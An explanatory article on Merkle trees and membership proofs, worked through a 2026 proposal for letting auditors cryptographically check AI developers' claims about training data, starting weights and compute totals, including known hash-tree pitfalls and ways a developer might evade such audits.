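# Merkle Membership Proofs for Training Batches and Layer Weights

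## Merkle trees and membership proofs

A Merkle tree is a data structure that reduces a large, ordered collection of data to one short value, the root. Anyone who holds the root can check that a given piece of data sits at a given place in the collection, using only the piece itself and at most a few dozen other short values. Ralph Merkle patented the idea in 1979. Bitcoin uses it to fix the transactions in each block, and the public logs of website certificates use it so that outsiders can catch a log operator who rewrites old entries.

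A company that trains a large AI model (the trainer) makes claims about which data it used, how much computing the run took and what the model started from. Outsiders mostly have to take its word. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026) proposes that the trainer publish one short hash before training starts, which fixes its dataset, starting weights and declared procedure. The trainer can later prove its claims against that hash to the party checking them (the auditor). Merkle trees make this workable because they allow what the paper calls "membership proofs for individual batches or layer weights at logarithmic cost".

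### Batches, weights and checkpoints

A large language model consists of billions of numbers, called weights, arranged in a stack of layers. Each layer's weights form a few large tables, and the model multiplies the layer's input by these tables before passing the result to the next layer. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues base their estimates on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion weights in 126 layers.

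Training sets these numbers by small corrections. At each step, the trainer runs the model on a batch, which is a set of text sequences from the dataset, and works out which way a small change to each weight would reduce the model's errors. An optimiser, commonly Adam, uses that information to calculate the actual change. Adam also uses a step counter and running averages for each weight, which it carries from step to step. These make up the optimiser state. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the model at some step. A full checkpoint includes the optimiser state, which is needed to continue the run exactly as it would have gone.

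To a computer all of these are long strings of bytes, and a hash function needs nothing more.

### Hash functions

A cryptographic hash function takes a string of any length and returns a short string of fixed length, called its hash. SHA-256, a common hash function, returns 32 bytes regardless of the input's length. The same input always gives the same hash, and changing a single bit of the input gives an unrelated hash.

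There are far more possible inputs than 32-byte outputs, so some different inputs must share a hash. Cryptographers call such a pair a collision, and a function is collision-resistant if nobody can find one in practice. For a 32-byte hash, the generic search takes about 2^128 attempts, which is too many to carry out. Collision resistance is an assumption based on the best known attacks, and it can fail. The older MD5 and SHA-1 were widely used for the same purpose until researchers found much faster ways to produce collisions.

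Publishing a file's hash commits the publisher to that file, as long as nobody can find collisions. A Merkle tree lets a trainer commit to a whole dataset by publishing only 32 bytes, and lets an auditor check a single batch quickly without the rest of the dataset. A single hash of the whole dataset would be just as short, but checking one batch would require the entire dataset. A separate hash for each batch would make single checks easy, but the published record would grow with the number of batches.

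### A tree over eight batches

In a run with eight batches, the trainer hashes each batch to get h1 to h8, the bottom row of the tree. It then joins neighbouring hashes in pairs and hashes each 64-byte result, so h12 = H(h1 ‖ h2), where H is the hash function and ‖ means "followed by". It repeats this on the four new values, then on the resulting two, which leaves a single value.

```
                        root
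                 /                \
           h1234                    h5678
          /     \                  /     \
       h12       h34            h56       h78
      /   \     /   \          /   \     /   \
     h1   h2   h3   h4        h5   h6   h7   h8
```

The trainer publishes the root. The pieces of data at the bottom, here the batches, are the leaves.

Months later the auditor asks for the sixth batch. The trainer hands over the batch and three hashes: h5, h78 and h1234. These are the siblings of the nodes on the way from the sixth leaf up to the root, and together they make up the Merkle path. Presenting a leaf with its path is an opening. The auditor then computes:

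```
h6    = H(batch 6)
h56   = H(h5 ‖ h6)
h5678 = H(h56 ‖ h78)
root  = H(h1234 ‖ h5678)
```

If the last value equals the published root, the auditor accepts that this batch is sixth in the collection. The batch's position determines which side each sibling goes on. Counting from zero, the sixth leaf is number 5, or 101 in binary. Reading the bits from right to left, the auditor puts its own value on the right for a 1 and on the left for a 0.

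A trainer can pass off a false sixth batch only by finding a collision, meaning two different inputs with the same hash. Suppose it gives the auditor some other data with three hashes of its own choosing, and the auditor's calculation still ends at the published root. Comparing that calculation with the original tree, from the root down, shows where the collision is. In both, the root is the hash of a 64-byte string. If the two strings differ, they are a collision. If they match, the auditor's value for h5678 equals the true one, and the same comparison applies one level down. If the strings match at all three levels, the auditor's h6 equals the true h6 even though the batches differ, so the two batches are a collision.

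That argument assumes that the trainer builds the tree honestly and cheats afterwards. If the trainer cheats from the start, each position still opens to at most one batch, because comparing the openings of two different batches that both pass at the same position would again give a collision. But a position may not open to any batch. The trainer could put 32 random bytes where h3 belongs, and no one would notice until an auditor asked for the third batch. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues similarly note that in their own protocol, freezing the commitments does not certify that the trainer still has the data needed to open them, so they treat availability as a separate requirement.

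### What it costs

Each level of the tree adds one hash to the path and has half as many nodes as the level below, so a path in a tree with n leaves holds about log2(n) hashes. With 2^30 leaves, roughly a billion, the path needs 30 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 960 bytes, and doubling the number of leaves adds another 32 bytes.

Opening several leaves together takes fewer hashes than opening each one separately. If the auditor asks for the fifth and sixth batches together, the trainer sends two hashes, h78 and h1234, instead of six, because the auditor can compute h5 and h6 from the batches. The saving is smaller when the leaves are scattered. For 1,024 sequences spread evenly over 2^30, separate paths take 983,040 bytes, while a joint opening needs 20 hashes per sequence, or 655,360 bytes, which is a third less. Scattered leaves are the realistic case for training data, since trainers shuffle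 their datasets and the sequences in a batch are seldom stored side by side.

Merkle proofs save work only for the auditor. To build the tree, the trainer must read and hash every byte it commits to, then compute one fewer inner node than there are leaves. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues put hashing speed at 80 to 120 GB per second on an Nvidia H100, a graphics processor (GPU) for AI work. One copy of the 405-billion-weight model takes up about 810 GB at two bytes per weight, so a single GPU would need about 7 to 10 seconds to hash it (calculated from these figures), and a training cluster can split the work across thousands of GPUs. An ordinary processor core running SHA-256 at the paper's figure of 1.9 cycles per byte would need eight or nine minutes at 3 GHz (also calculated). A one-off commitment to the starting weights therefore takes little computation. Committing to the weights after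 every step takes more, because each step changes weights in every layer and the trainer has to rebuild the tree.

### The choice of leaf

An opening contains the leaf as well as the hashes on its path, and only the number of hashes grows logarithmically with the number of leaves. Designers choose how much data each leaf holds, and for model weights this choice affects the size of the opening far more than the path length does. The table below is calculated from 810 GB of weights, assuming 126 layers of equal size and ignoring the model's input and output embedding tables.

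| Leaf | Number of leaves | Hashes in a path | Sent per opening | Size of all hashes in the tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One layer (6.4 GB) | 126 | 7 | 6.4 GB | 8 KB |
| 1 MB | about 770,000 | 20 | 1.05 MB | 49 MB |
| 64 KB | about 12.4 million | 24 | 66 KB | 0.8 GB |
| One weight (2 bytes) | 405 billion | 39 | 1.25 KB | 26 TB |

With one leaf per layer, the path is only 224 bytes, but the auditor must receive all 6.4 GB of a layer to check any part of it, which is a problem for a trainer who wants to keep its weights secret. With one leaf per weight, the hashes take up over thirty times as much space as the weights. Leaves of 64 KB are a good compromise, since an opening is about a hundred thousand times smaller than a layer and the tree adds only 0.1% to storage. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues choose 16 to 64 KB for the related purpose of committing to the traffic between machines in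 a cluster, where they also have to account for the computation needed to check paths inside a proof system.

The order in which the weights go into the leaves affects how much data an auditor has to open, though the root is equally sound either way. In the 405-billion-weight model, one of the tables in each layer has 16,384 rows and 53,248 columns. To recompute a single number in the layer's output, an auditor needs one column of that table, which is 32 KB of data. If the trainer stored the table column by column, the whole column lies in one 64 KB leaf. If the trainer stored it row by row, successive entries of the column lie about 106 KB apart, each in a different leaf, and the auditor has to open 16,384 leaves, which comes to just over a gigabyte.

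For training data, the contents of a leaf also determine what an opening can prove. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes a scheme for proving how someone adapted an existing model. Each leaf is the hash of an example, its label and metadata recording the source, the licence and a digest of the preprocessing. An opening therefore proves which licence the trainer recorded for that example when it published the root, but not whether that licence was the true one.

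### Binding, hiding and zero knowledge

A published root is what cryptographers call a commitment, a value that fixes some data without displaying it. A commitment can have two properties, and people easily assume it has both when it has only one.

A commitment is binding if the person who published it cannot later open it to different data. The collision argument above establishes this for each position under a Merkle root. A commitment is hiding if the published value reveals nothing about the data behind it, which requires randomness. *ZKBoost* (2026), a system for proving that someone trained a decision-tree model correctly, defines a commitment as c ← Com(m; r), where m is the message and r is a random value. A bare hash tree has no r. Its root and inner values depend only on the data, so identical data always give identical hashes.

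When the trainer opened the sixth batch, it sent h5, the hash of the fifth. An auditor with a good guess at the fifth batch can hash the guess and compare it with h5. A salt, which is a secret random value hashed together with each leaf, prevents this. Without a salt, the tree is binding but not hiding. In their security analysis, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues need only the binding of the tensor and weight commitments for their guarantee against cheating (a tensor is a table of numbers with any number of dimensions). They need hiding for the random value that the auditor will use to choose what to check, since a trainer who knew it early could cheat in the places that won't be checked.

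Even a hiding commitment does not conceal a leaf once the trainer opens it for the auditor. Keeping the leaf private requires a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces a verifier that a statement is true without revealing anything else. *Fairly Compensated Distributed Information Retrieval and Augmentation for AI Agents* (2026) uses the usual formal definition, which has a public input x, a private witness w and a relation R that anyone can check quickly given both. The prover shows that it has some w for which (x, w) satisfies R. For membership, x is the root and the position, w is the leaf with its path, and R holds when the four-line calculation above, or its longer equivalent, produces the root.

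Such a proof system needs three properties. Completeness means that an honest prover convinces the verifier. Soundness means that a prover without a valid witness fails, except with negligible probability. Zero knowledge means that an efficient program given only x could produce something indistinguishable from what the verifier sees during the exchange. Since the verifier could have run that program itself, it learns nothing about w from the exchange.

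### When a valid path proves membership

The collision argument depends on the easily missed assumptions that the leaves being compared are at the same depth, that both parties know the tree's shape, and that everyone agrees which bytes represent which data. Implementers have got each of these wrong or found it hard to get right, and the best-documented cases come from Bitcoin.

#### Leaves and inner nodes

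In the eight-batch tree, the 64-byte string h5 ‖ h6 hashes to h56. If the trainer presents this string as a batch, with h78 and h1234 as its path, the auditor's calculation ends at the published root. The trainer has then passed off 64 bytes that were never training data as a leaf, without finding a collision. Likewise, the four strings h1 ‖ h2, h3 ‖ h4, h5 ‖ h6 and h7 ‖ h8 form a four-leaf collection with the same root as the eight batches. Cryptographers call this a second-preimage attack, in which someone starts from one input and finds another with the same hash.

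The reverse trick, passing off a leaf as an inner node, is more useful to a cheat. Bitcoin hashes transactions and inner nodes in the same way, and a transaction can be exactly 64 bytes long. An attacker can therefore try to create a valid transaction whose second half equals the hash of a fake one, get it into a block, and later present it as an inner node with the fake transaction underneath. This fools light clients, which are programs that check a path against a block's header without downloading the block. *Weaknesses in Bitcoin's Merkle Root Construction* (2019) estimates that the attack takes about 2^81 attempts, plus a separate and much smaller search to fund the transaction, compared with 2^128 attempts for a collision. It also cites lower estimates by Sergio Lerner (2^72) and Peter Todd (2^60).

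Nearly all of that work goes into meeting Bitcoin's rules for transaction format. A trainer that fills the leaves itself, without such rules, would have to do almost none of it. It could take two batches F and G, write the 64 bytes H(F) ‖ H(G) into one slot as a "record", and later open the slot as that record or, with a path one step longer, as F or G. If the leaves held weights, the record would not look malformed to the auditor, because any 64 bytes can be read as 32 two-byte numbers.

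The remedy is to hash leaves and inner nodes differently, which cryptographers call domain separation. The standard form comes from Certificate Transparency, the system of public logs for website certificates. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, RFC 9162) defines a leaf's hash as HASH(0x00 ‖ data) and an inner node's as HASH(0x01 ‖ left ‖ right), where 0x00 and 0x01 are single bytes. No string can start with both, so passing one kind of node off as the other would again require a collision. The rule goes back to the earlier version of the standard, RFC 6962. The Go programming language's package index, pkg.go.dev (2025), lists the two bytes as named constants in certificate-log code, with second-preimage resistance as the reason.

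Knowing the tree's depth would also have stopped the Bitcoin attack. A block's header does not include the number of transactions, so a light client cannot tell that a path is one step too long. An auditor who knows the number of leaves can reject such a path.

#### Collections that do not fill the tree

Eight batches pair up at every level of the tree, but six or seven leave an unpaired node at some level, and the designer has to decide what to do with it. Bitcoin paired it with a copy of itself. In August 2012, Voight (2012) showed in *Full Disclosure* that, under this rule, the lists [a, b, c] and [a, b, c, c] have the same root, as do [a, b, c, d, e, f] and [a, b, c, d, e, f, e, f].

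The flaw, CVE-2012-2459, let an attacker knock individual machines off the network. The attacker took a genuine new block, repeated some transactions at the end and sent the result to a victim. The victim's software rejected the block because it spent the same money twice. But the block had the same hash as the genuine one, so the software then refused the genuine one as well and got stuck. Developers had patched the bug before Voight's disclosure, and Bitcoin Optech's *Merkle tree vulnerabilities* reports no known case of anyone exploiting it. One variant entered Bitcoin's main software in 2016 and stayed until 2017, and developers found and fixed another in 2023. Monero Research Lab traced an exploit in the CryptoNote family of currencies to the same problem of handling a number of transactions that is not a power of two.

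Under Bitcoin's rule, a root over six training batches is also a root over eight batches in which the model saw the fifth and sixth twice. A trainer could therefore choose after the run which of the two sequences it had committed to, even though they require different amounts of computation. Bitcoin's fix is to check for repeated entries, but this suits training data badly because large text collections contain legitimate duplicates.

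A better repair is to drop the copying. Laurie and colleagues split a list of n entries at the largest power of two smaller than n, then split each part the same way, so the number of entries alone determines the shape of the tree. Paths then differ slightly in length. In their seven-leaf example, the first leaf needs three hashes and the last needs two. The auditor must know n, and the checking procedure starts by rejecting any position at or beyond it. The trainer must therefore publish the number of leaves next to the root.

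#### Position, shape and byte format

A Merkle root commits to a sequence of bytes. It does not record which layer the bytes belong to, or whether they form a 16,384 by 53,248 matrix or a 53,248 by 16,384 one. Both parties must agree on these details beforehand.

*OVIG* (2026), a protocol for checking outsourced training, ties each leaf to its position by hashing it together with its index as H(i ‖ X_i), where X_i is the i-th record of a dataset or the i-th chunk of a large tensor. Moving a chunk to another position therefore changes its hash. The index also prevents the duplication trick, because a second copy of a batch at a later position hashes to a different value. However, it does not replace the tag bytes of Certificate Transparency, because an index followed by data can still total 64 bytes and be mistaken for an inner node.

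The shape of a Merkle tree can help an auditor detect a false declaration. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues consider a trainer who declares a small model, to stay under a legal threshold on computing, but trains a wider one. The tree over the wider model's weights has its leaves at different offsets, so a path for any challenged position will not match the declared shape. They conclude that a single opening of the starting weights reveals the false declaration. This holds if the checker works out the expected offset and depth from the declared specification, but not if the trainer can supply them along with the path.

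*OVIG* computes the Merkle root over a "canonical serialization", an agreed way of turning an object into bytes. Without one, an honest trainer who saves the same weights with another library, or in another order, gets a different root and fails the check. A leaf that hashes an example, a label and some metadata joined end to end, as in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, must also mark where each field ends. Otherwise, the same bytes can be split into a different example and label.

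This can be hard in practice, as with the network traffic that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues want to commit to. GPUs in a cluster exchange tensors through NCCL, Nvidia's communication library, whose byte layout is not a stable public interface. The layout changes with buffer sizes, thread counts and the algorithm the library selects, and some of the traffic consists of partial sums that correspond to no slice of any tensor. A number that straddles the boundary between two leaves takes two openings to check instead of one. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest a patched version of the library, a separate layer that puts the traffic into a standard form, or a documented mode supported by Nvidia. They list the mapping from tensors to bytes on the wire as an open problem and call it the central engineering problem of their network check.

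## Opening batches and weights under one published commitment: a 2026 proposal for frontier pre-training

Some laws single out AI models by the amount of computing used to train them. The European Union's AI Act treats a general-purpose model as posing systemic risk if its training took more than about 10^25 floating-point operations. A US executive order of 2023 used a threshold of 10^26 until it was revoked in 2025. Both relied on developers to report their own totals. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues want an auditor to be able to check the total, and they treat compute thresholds as the first use of their protocol.

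The protocol covers pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns from a large body of text. It applies only to dense models, which use all their weights on every token (a word or piece of a word). It does not yet cover reinforcement learning after pre-training, runs spread over several data centres, or mixture-of-experts models, which use a fraction of their weights on each token. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues start with dense pre-training because it is the simplest case and because every later version of a model descends from a pre-training run. They concede that the excluded cases are increasingly important at the frontier.

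### The commitment

Before training starts, the trainer publishes

```
h_commit = H( H(arch_spec) ‖ R(dataset) ‖ R(W0) )
```

Here R(X) is the Merkle root over X, and W0 is the starting weights. The remaining part, arch_spec, is a machine-readable description of one complete training step. For each layer, it lists the operations of the forward pass, which computes the model's output, and of the backward pass (backpropagation), which computes how each weight contributed to the error. It also specifies the optimiser's update, the dimensions of every matrix, the batch size, the seed for shuffling the dataset, the division of work between machines, and the tensors whose roots the trainer must publish during the run.

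The description fixes the order in which the GPU adds numbers, because computers round after each addition. In 32-bit floating point, adding 1 to 16,777,216 twice leaves it unchanged, but adding the two 1s together first and then adding the result gives 16,777,218. Two honest runs that add the same numbers in different orders can therefore end with different weights and different roots.

An auditor cannot extract the three inner values from h_commit, so the trainer has to publish them too, which takes another 96 bytes. Because the outer hash covers all three, the trainer cannot later pair the dataset of one run with the starting weights of another. Both parties also need to agree on the order of the values, since a different order gives a different hash. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues put the dataset root before the weight root in their main text but after it in two appendices.

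The auditor sees only the hash of arch_spec, which protects the model's design. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) points out that zero-knowledge proofs of training normally reveal the training procedure, often a trade secret, because it is built into the public checking algorithm. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues avoid this by making the procedure an input. Their proof checker is a single public program that reads arch_spec as private data, confirms that it matches the published hash, and then performs the checks specified in it. The same program would work for a 10-million-weight prototype and a trillion-weight model.

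To enforce a compute threshold, the trainer adds the hash of a list of public claims to the commitment, such as the maximum number of operations in the run. Each proof about a training step then carries a running total:

```
F(t) = F(t−1) + F_step(arch_spec, t),   with F(t) ≤ max_total_flops
```

This takes one addition and one comparison per proof. But the count starts at W0, and the commitment does not show where W0 came from. A trainer could train a model in secret, commit to the result as its "starting" weights, and count from zero. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list proving the origin of the starting weights as a future upgrade. The proof would need an exact public specification of how the trainer generates random initial weights. Until such a proof exists, the threshold applies only to computing done after the commitment.

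### The genesis proof

The commitment alone is only a statement of intent, and the genesis proof connects it to an actual computation. After the trainer publishes h_commit, the auditor picks random positions in the dataset. The trainer runs one full training step from W0 on the sequences at those positions, then proves in zero knowledge that each sequence sits at its stated position under R(dataset) and that the step followed arch_spec. Proving the positions takes one Merkle path per sequence. The resulting weights, W1, start the public record of the run.

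The auditor must choose which positions to open after the commitment is published. If the trainer knew the positions earlier, it could prepare a convenient batch or compute the step in advance.

With the genesis proof, the auditor may also catch a trainer that replaced some leaf hashes with random bytes. If 5% of the leaf hashes were replaced, 128 random positions would include at least one of them with 99.9% probability. At 1%, the probability falls to 72% (both calculated).

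The proof comes from a zkVM, a system that proves a program ran correctly on private inputs. The zkVM translates the program into equations called constraints, and proving time grows with their number. A whole training step would require far too many constraints, so the trainer reruns the step on ordinary GPUs and supplies the results as untrusted "hints". The checker uses a Merkle path to tie each hint to a published root, then redoes the arithmetic that connects the hints to each other. Special-purpose circuits called precompiles keep the number of constraints low. The most important one multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running sum, using an estimated 90 constraints.

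Even this takes too much computation to do for every number in the step, most of which come from multiplying large matrices. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues therefore have the auditor recompute only 4,605 random entries of each product. If at least 1% of the entries are wrong, the chance of missing all of them is about 10^−20. Smaller deviations are more likely to go undetected. The auditor can't rely on Freivalds' algorithm, a well-known shortcut that checks whether C = A·B by comparing A(Br) with Cr for a random vector r. It takes far less work than computing the full product, but the two sides add numbers in different orders, so floating-point rounding would make an honest trainer fail the test.

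### One matrix entry in a two-machine example

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues illustrate the checks with a two-layer network that runs on two machines. The first machine multiplies its input by the weight matrix W1, applies ReLU (a function that replaces negative numbers with zero) and sends the result to the second machine. At every step, the trainer publishes Merkle roots over the layer's input, the product and the ReLU output. A device on the cable between the machines publishes a root over the bytes that pass through it.

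Suppose the auditor asks about the entry in row r and column j of the first product. The checker then does the following:

1. It reads row r of the input and checks its path to the input root.
2. It reads column j of W1 and checks its path to the root over the weights at that step.
3. It multiplies the row by the column, adding in the declared order, compares the result with the claimed entry, and checks that entry's path to the product root.
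4. It looks up the entry's ReLU value in a table of all 65,536 possible 16-bit numbers and checks that value's path to the ReLU output root.
5. It works out from arch_spec where this value should appear in the network message, reads the block of bytes at that place, checks the block's path to the device's root, and confirms that the bytes match.

If every check succeeds, the program outputs "PASS" along with the roots it used. The auditor compares those roots with the trainer's record and the device's record, but never sees the row, the column or the message. The proof is about 200 KB, and a laptop can verify it in milliseconds.

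A trainer that used different weights would fail the second or third check, and one that sent different numbers to the other machine would fail the last. However, the printed program doesn't connect the input row to R(dataset), so a full version would need another path for that. It would also need a continuity proof to show that the weight root for this step follows from the previous one.

With layers 1,024 numbers wide and 100 sampled entries per tensor, the example takes about 25 million constraints. The two matrix multiplications account for 18 million, the network check for 6 million, and the trainer's own Merkle paths for 0.9 million.

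### Why the protocol uses two hash functions

The checker follows paths in two kinds of tree. The trainer builds its trees with Poseidon, a hash function designed for use inside proofs, and the network device builds its trees with SHA-256.

Poseidon multiplies and adds numbers modulo a prime, as the proof system does, so one Poseidon hash takes only about 75 constraints. But network cards and programmable chips compute it at less than 1 GB per second, while the traffic between machines in a large cluster can reach several hundred GB per second. SHA-256 shuffles and combines individual bits, which chips do very quickly, but inside a proof each 64-byte block takes about 7,500 constraints. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues therefore use each function where it is efficient. Some systems built on the Ethereum blockchain split their hashing in the same way.

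The 2026 proposal states that a Merkle path takes about 1,500 constraints with Poseidon at a depth of 30 levels, and 150,000 with SHA-256 at a depth of 20. The Poseidon figure is wrong for that depth, because 30 levels at 75 constraints each make 2,250, and 1,500 is the total for 20 levels. At equal depth, SHA-256 takes a hundred times as many constraints as Poseidon.

For the network record, leaf size again matters more than path length, because the checker must hash the whole leaf to check a single number in it. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues give these costs, in constraints, for opening one leaf of a 1 GB message:

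| Leaf size | Levels | Path | Hashing the leaf | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 bytes | 25 | 190,000 | 7,500 | 200,000 |
| 16 KB | 16 | 120,000 | 1.9 million | 2 million |
| 64 KB | 14 | 105,000 | 7.5 million | 7.6 million |
| 1 MB | 10 | 75,000 | 120 million | 120 million |

The smallest leaves give proofs with the fewest constraints, but the device must then track far more boundaries between leaves, and these do not line up with network packets. Leaves of 16 to 64 KB are therefore a compromise. Without a tree, the checker would have to hash the whole gigabyte, which would take about 10^11 constraints.

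### The cost of proving a full step

For a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate 2.6 × 10^13 constraints for a full step. They assume each GPU can prove a million constraints per second, so 1,024 GPUs would take about 7 hours and cost roughly $14,000. With 16,384 GPUs, it would take about 25 minutes.

This estimate covers only 2,048 tokens, or one sequence at the assumed length. Larger batches need more computation because the backward pass adds up a contribution from every token to calculate each weight's correction. By the same method, a genesis proof on 128 sequences would take about 34 hours on 1,024 GPUs (calculated). Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues describe a batch of 128 as a way to reduce the computation needed for the genesis proof, but their own formula for that computation does not support this.

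Real batches are even larger. At the proposal's figure of 3.8 × 10^25 operations for the whole run, 100,000 steps would process about 156 million tokens each (also calculated). A practical proof would have to sample within the batch as well, which adds another way to miss a false value.

#### Do Merkle paths really take under 0.1% of the proof?

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues say that checking Merkle paths accounts for well under 0.1% of the proof. They count six paths for each of 4,605 sampled entries, or about 41 million of the 210 billion constraints per layer. The calculation below tests that claim using their figures, but it is not theirs.

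To recompute one entry of a matrix product with an inner dimension of 16,384, the width of the 405-billion-weight model, the checker needs a row of 16,384 inputs and a column of 16,384 weights. The arithmetic requires 16,384 × 90, or about 1.5 million, constraints. If each number is a separate leaf with its own path, the paths require 32,768 × 1,500, or about 49 million. That is 33 times as many as the arithmetic, and it would lengthen the full-step proof from 7 hours to about a week.

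Six paths are enough only if a whole row or column forms one leaf, as in the two-machine example. The checker then has to hash the entire row inside the proof. A row of 16,384 two-byte numbers takes up 32 KB. If each Poseidon hash takes in 64 bytes, as it does when it joins two 32-byte hashes, the row needs 512 hashes, or about 38,000 constraints. The row and the column, with their paths, take about 79,000 constraints. This is hundreds of times fewer than a path for every number would take, but still about 5% of the arithmetic, well above the stated share.

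No single storage order suits both passes. The forward pass uses columns of weights, but the backward pass uses rows of the same weights to carry the error back to the previous layer. If each column is a leaf, the checker has to hash the entire matrix to get one row. For a square matrix of this width, that takes about 630 million constraints, far too many to repeat for every sampled entry.

The checker can avoid this by hashing each matrix once and reusing the result for all the entries it samples. Hashing all 810 GB of weights would take about 950 billion constraints, or 4% of the full-step proof. Or the trainer could publish two roots for each matrix, one over its rows and one over its columns, along with a proof that both cover the same numbers.

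The computation needed to bind numbers to their roots looks manageable, but it depends on a layout that the proposal does not specify. In a full-step proof, most of the saving would come from hashing large blocks once, and the logarithmic path length would hardly matter. Short paths are more useful in the genesis proof, which opens a few sequences from a huge dataset.

### Detecting an undeclared model or undeclared data

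A trainer might evade a compute threshold by using a larger model, more data or more steps than it declared. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues argue that each of these is easier to detect than an arbitrary deviation.

A single opening of the starting weights reveals a model that is wider than declared through the shape of its tree. A model that is deeper than declared can be detected in the backward pass, because the error signal passes through the additional layers before reaching the last declared layer and so will not match the one that arch_spec implies.

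Both arguments assume that the trainer publishes roots from the model it is actually training. A careful cheat could instead declare a narrow model, commit to narrow starting weights, run the genesis step on them, and train the wide model separately. The opening and the genesis proof would both still succeed.

For undeclared data, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues give a formula. The seed in arch_spec determines which sequences belong in each batch. If the trainer uses α times as much data as it committed to, only 1/α of its inputs come from the committed dataset. A randomly chosen input then passes with probability 1/α, and Q independent openings detect the extra data with probability

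```
P = 1 − α^(−Q)
```

For about 99% certainty, the auditor needs 2 openings if the trainer used ten times the declared data, 7 if it used twice as much, and 49 if it used 10% more. The check therefore suits compute thresholds, where only large excesses matter. It is much weaker against a trainer that slips a small amount of forbidden text into a huge dataset, because at 0.1% extra data the same certainty takes about 4,600 openings (calculated).

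Extra training steps would show up in the network traffic. Machines in a large run exchange data at every step, so the auditor can compare the number of exchanges the network device detected with the number of steps in the trainer's record.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that a compute-threshold check of this kind would cost $15,000 to $25,000. They allow for 500 to 1,000 full-step proofs to check a trainer that might cheat on anything, which would cost $7 million to $14 million in total.

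### Why the auditor needs its own network record

The trainer supplies every root in the protocol except the device's root. Suppose it runs a large secret model on most of its cluster and the small declared model on a few spare machines, then publishes the roots of the small run. Every path will be valid and every calculation correct, because the small run happened. Merkle proofs show only that data match a commitment, not what the rest of the hardware was doing.

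This is why there is a device on the cable. In the stronger version, the auditor owns the device, which passively copies the traffic, puts it into a standard form and hashes it into a SHA-256 tree. In the weaker version, the trainer's own network cards do the hashing, and their built-in security hardware signs the result. Trainers could adopt the weaker version sooner, but the auditor has to trust the cards' manufacturer and software. In both versions, the published run has to match the bytes that travelled between the machines.

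The record still does not cover traffic between GPUs inside the same machine, which uses a separate connection, or machines that have no device attached. The device is also unfinished. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues call for open hardware that can hash at least 400 gigabits per second, which they list as an open problem. Nvidia's BlueField-3 network card can hash about 80 gigabits (10 GB) per second.

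*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, by Cankaya of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes this difficulty for a system designed for use between rival states. By default, Cankaya would monitor the links that carry requests and responses in and out of a group of machines. The links that carry tensors between GPUs have much higher bandwidth and are harder to tap without slowing the work. Monitoring training would mean either drawing the boundary around the whole cluster or tapping those faster links, probably by recording only random samples of the traffic. Random samples would not provide the complete tree that the Merkle protocol needs. Whether passive optical taps work at all at modern link speeds is still being tested.

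### Is this feasible at frontier scale?

Earlier work on AI governance was sceptical of cryptographic proofs. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) called cryptographic methods for training models and proving their outputs "nonviable" for verifying large training runs because they are inefficient. Shavit instead proposed that chips occasionally log a hash of the weights in their memory. The trainer would keep a full transcript of the run, and inspectors would check that it explains the logged weights. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Baker, Kulp, Marks and colleagues (2025), also discusses network taps and partial re-execution. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues report that Baker and colleagues put the overhead of zero-knowledge proofs at about 500,000 times the cost of training, and expected such proofs to reveal the model's architecture.

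Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues reply that these problems come from how people have built the proofs so far. They estimate an overhead of 2% to 10% for the trainer and a working proof of concept within about 36 months, compared with six to ten years for special verification chips.

The 2% to 10% figure covers only the extra work during training, mainly making the GPUs' results exactly repeatable and hashing tensors. It excludes proving, which still takes far more compute. An H100 performs at most about 10^15 operations per second, so it needs about 5 seconds to run the forward and backward passes on 2,048 tokens. The estimated proof takes 26 million GPU-seconds, about five million times as long. The ratio falls for very large batches, but by the same method it stays above 100,000 (all calculated).

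The proposal avoids most of the cost of proving training steps by proving very few of them, so it does not refute the older estimate of the cost per step. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest about 10,000 small checks, 600 medium ones and 10 full steps over a run of 100,000 steps. They estimate the cost at $326,000, or 0.33% of a $100 million training budget. Whether this is feasible as verification depends on how much certainty an auditor needs about the unchecked steps.

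Most of the numbers are also untested. The main exception is the slowdown from making results repeatable, which Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues measured at 1.6% to 8.2% while training a 7-billion-weight model on eight GPUs. All the figures for the 405-billion-weight model are estimates, including the hashing overhead and the proof times. The researchers say that a million constraints per second per GPU may be optimistic, and that a multiplication and addition could take 50 to 150 constraints.

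Existing systems are far from this goal. *zkDL* (Sun and Zhang, 2023) presents a zero-knowledge proof of neural-network training that includes backpropagation, and Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues credit it with handling tens of millions of weights. But it covers image-type networks and uses exact integer arithmetic rather than the floating-point arithmetic GPUs use. For language models, the closest results are for fine-tuning, which adjusts an existing model. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) calls methods that train only a small add-on to a fixed model the natural starting point for such proofs. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* uses such a method, and its guarantee holds only within a tolerance for rounded and approximated numbers.

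Nobody has yet demonstrated a zero-knowledge proof of backpropagation for a full language model in native floating-point arithmetic. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues call this the riskiest of their thirteen open problems. Their first target is a transformer with at least a million weights. They say the protocol will need a redesign if even that is impossible.

Cankaya proposes that both sides' computers rerun randomly chosen pieces of work in isolated rooms inside the data centre, with zero-knowledge proofs as a "tentative plan B" for when they mature. Cankaya also doubts that a total count of training operations is enough to enforce an agreement between rival states, because the count reveals little about what a model is or how its owner uses it. A compute-threshold proof would leave those questions open even if the protocol worked as intended.

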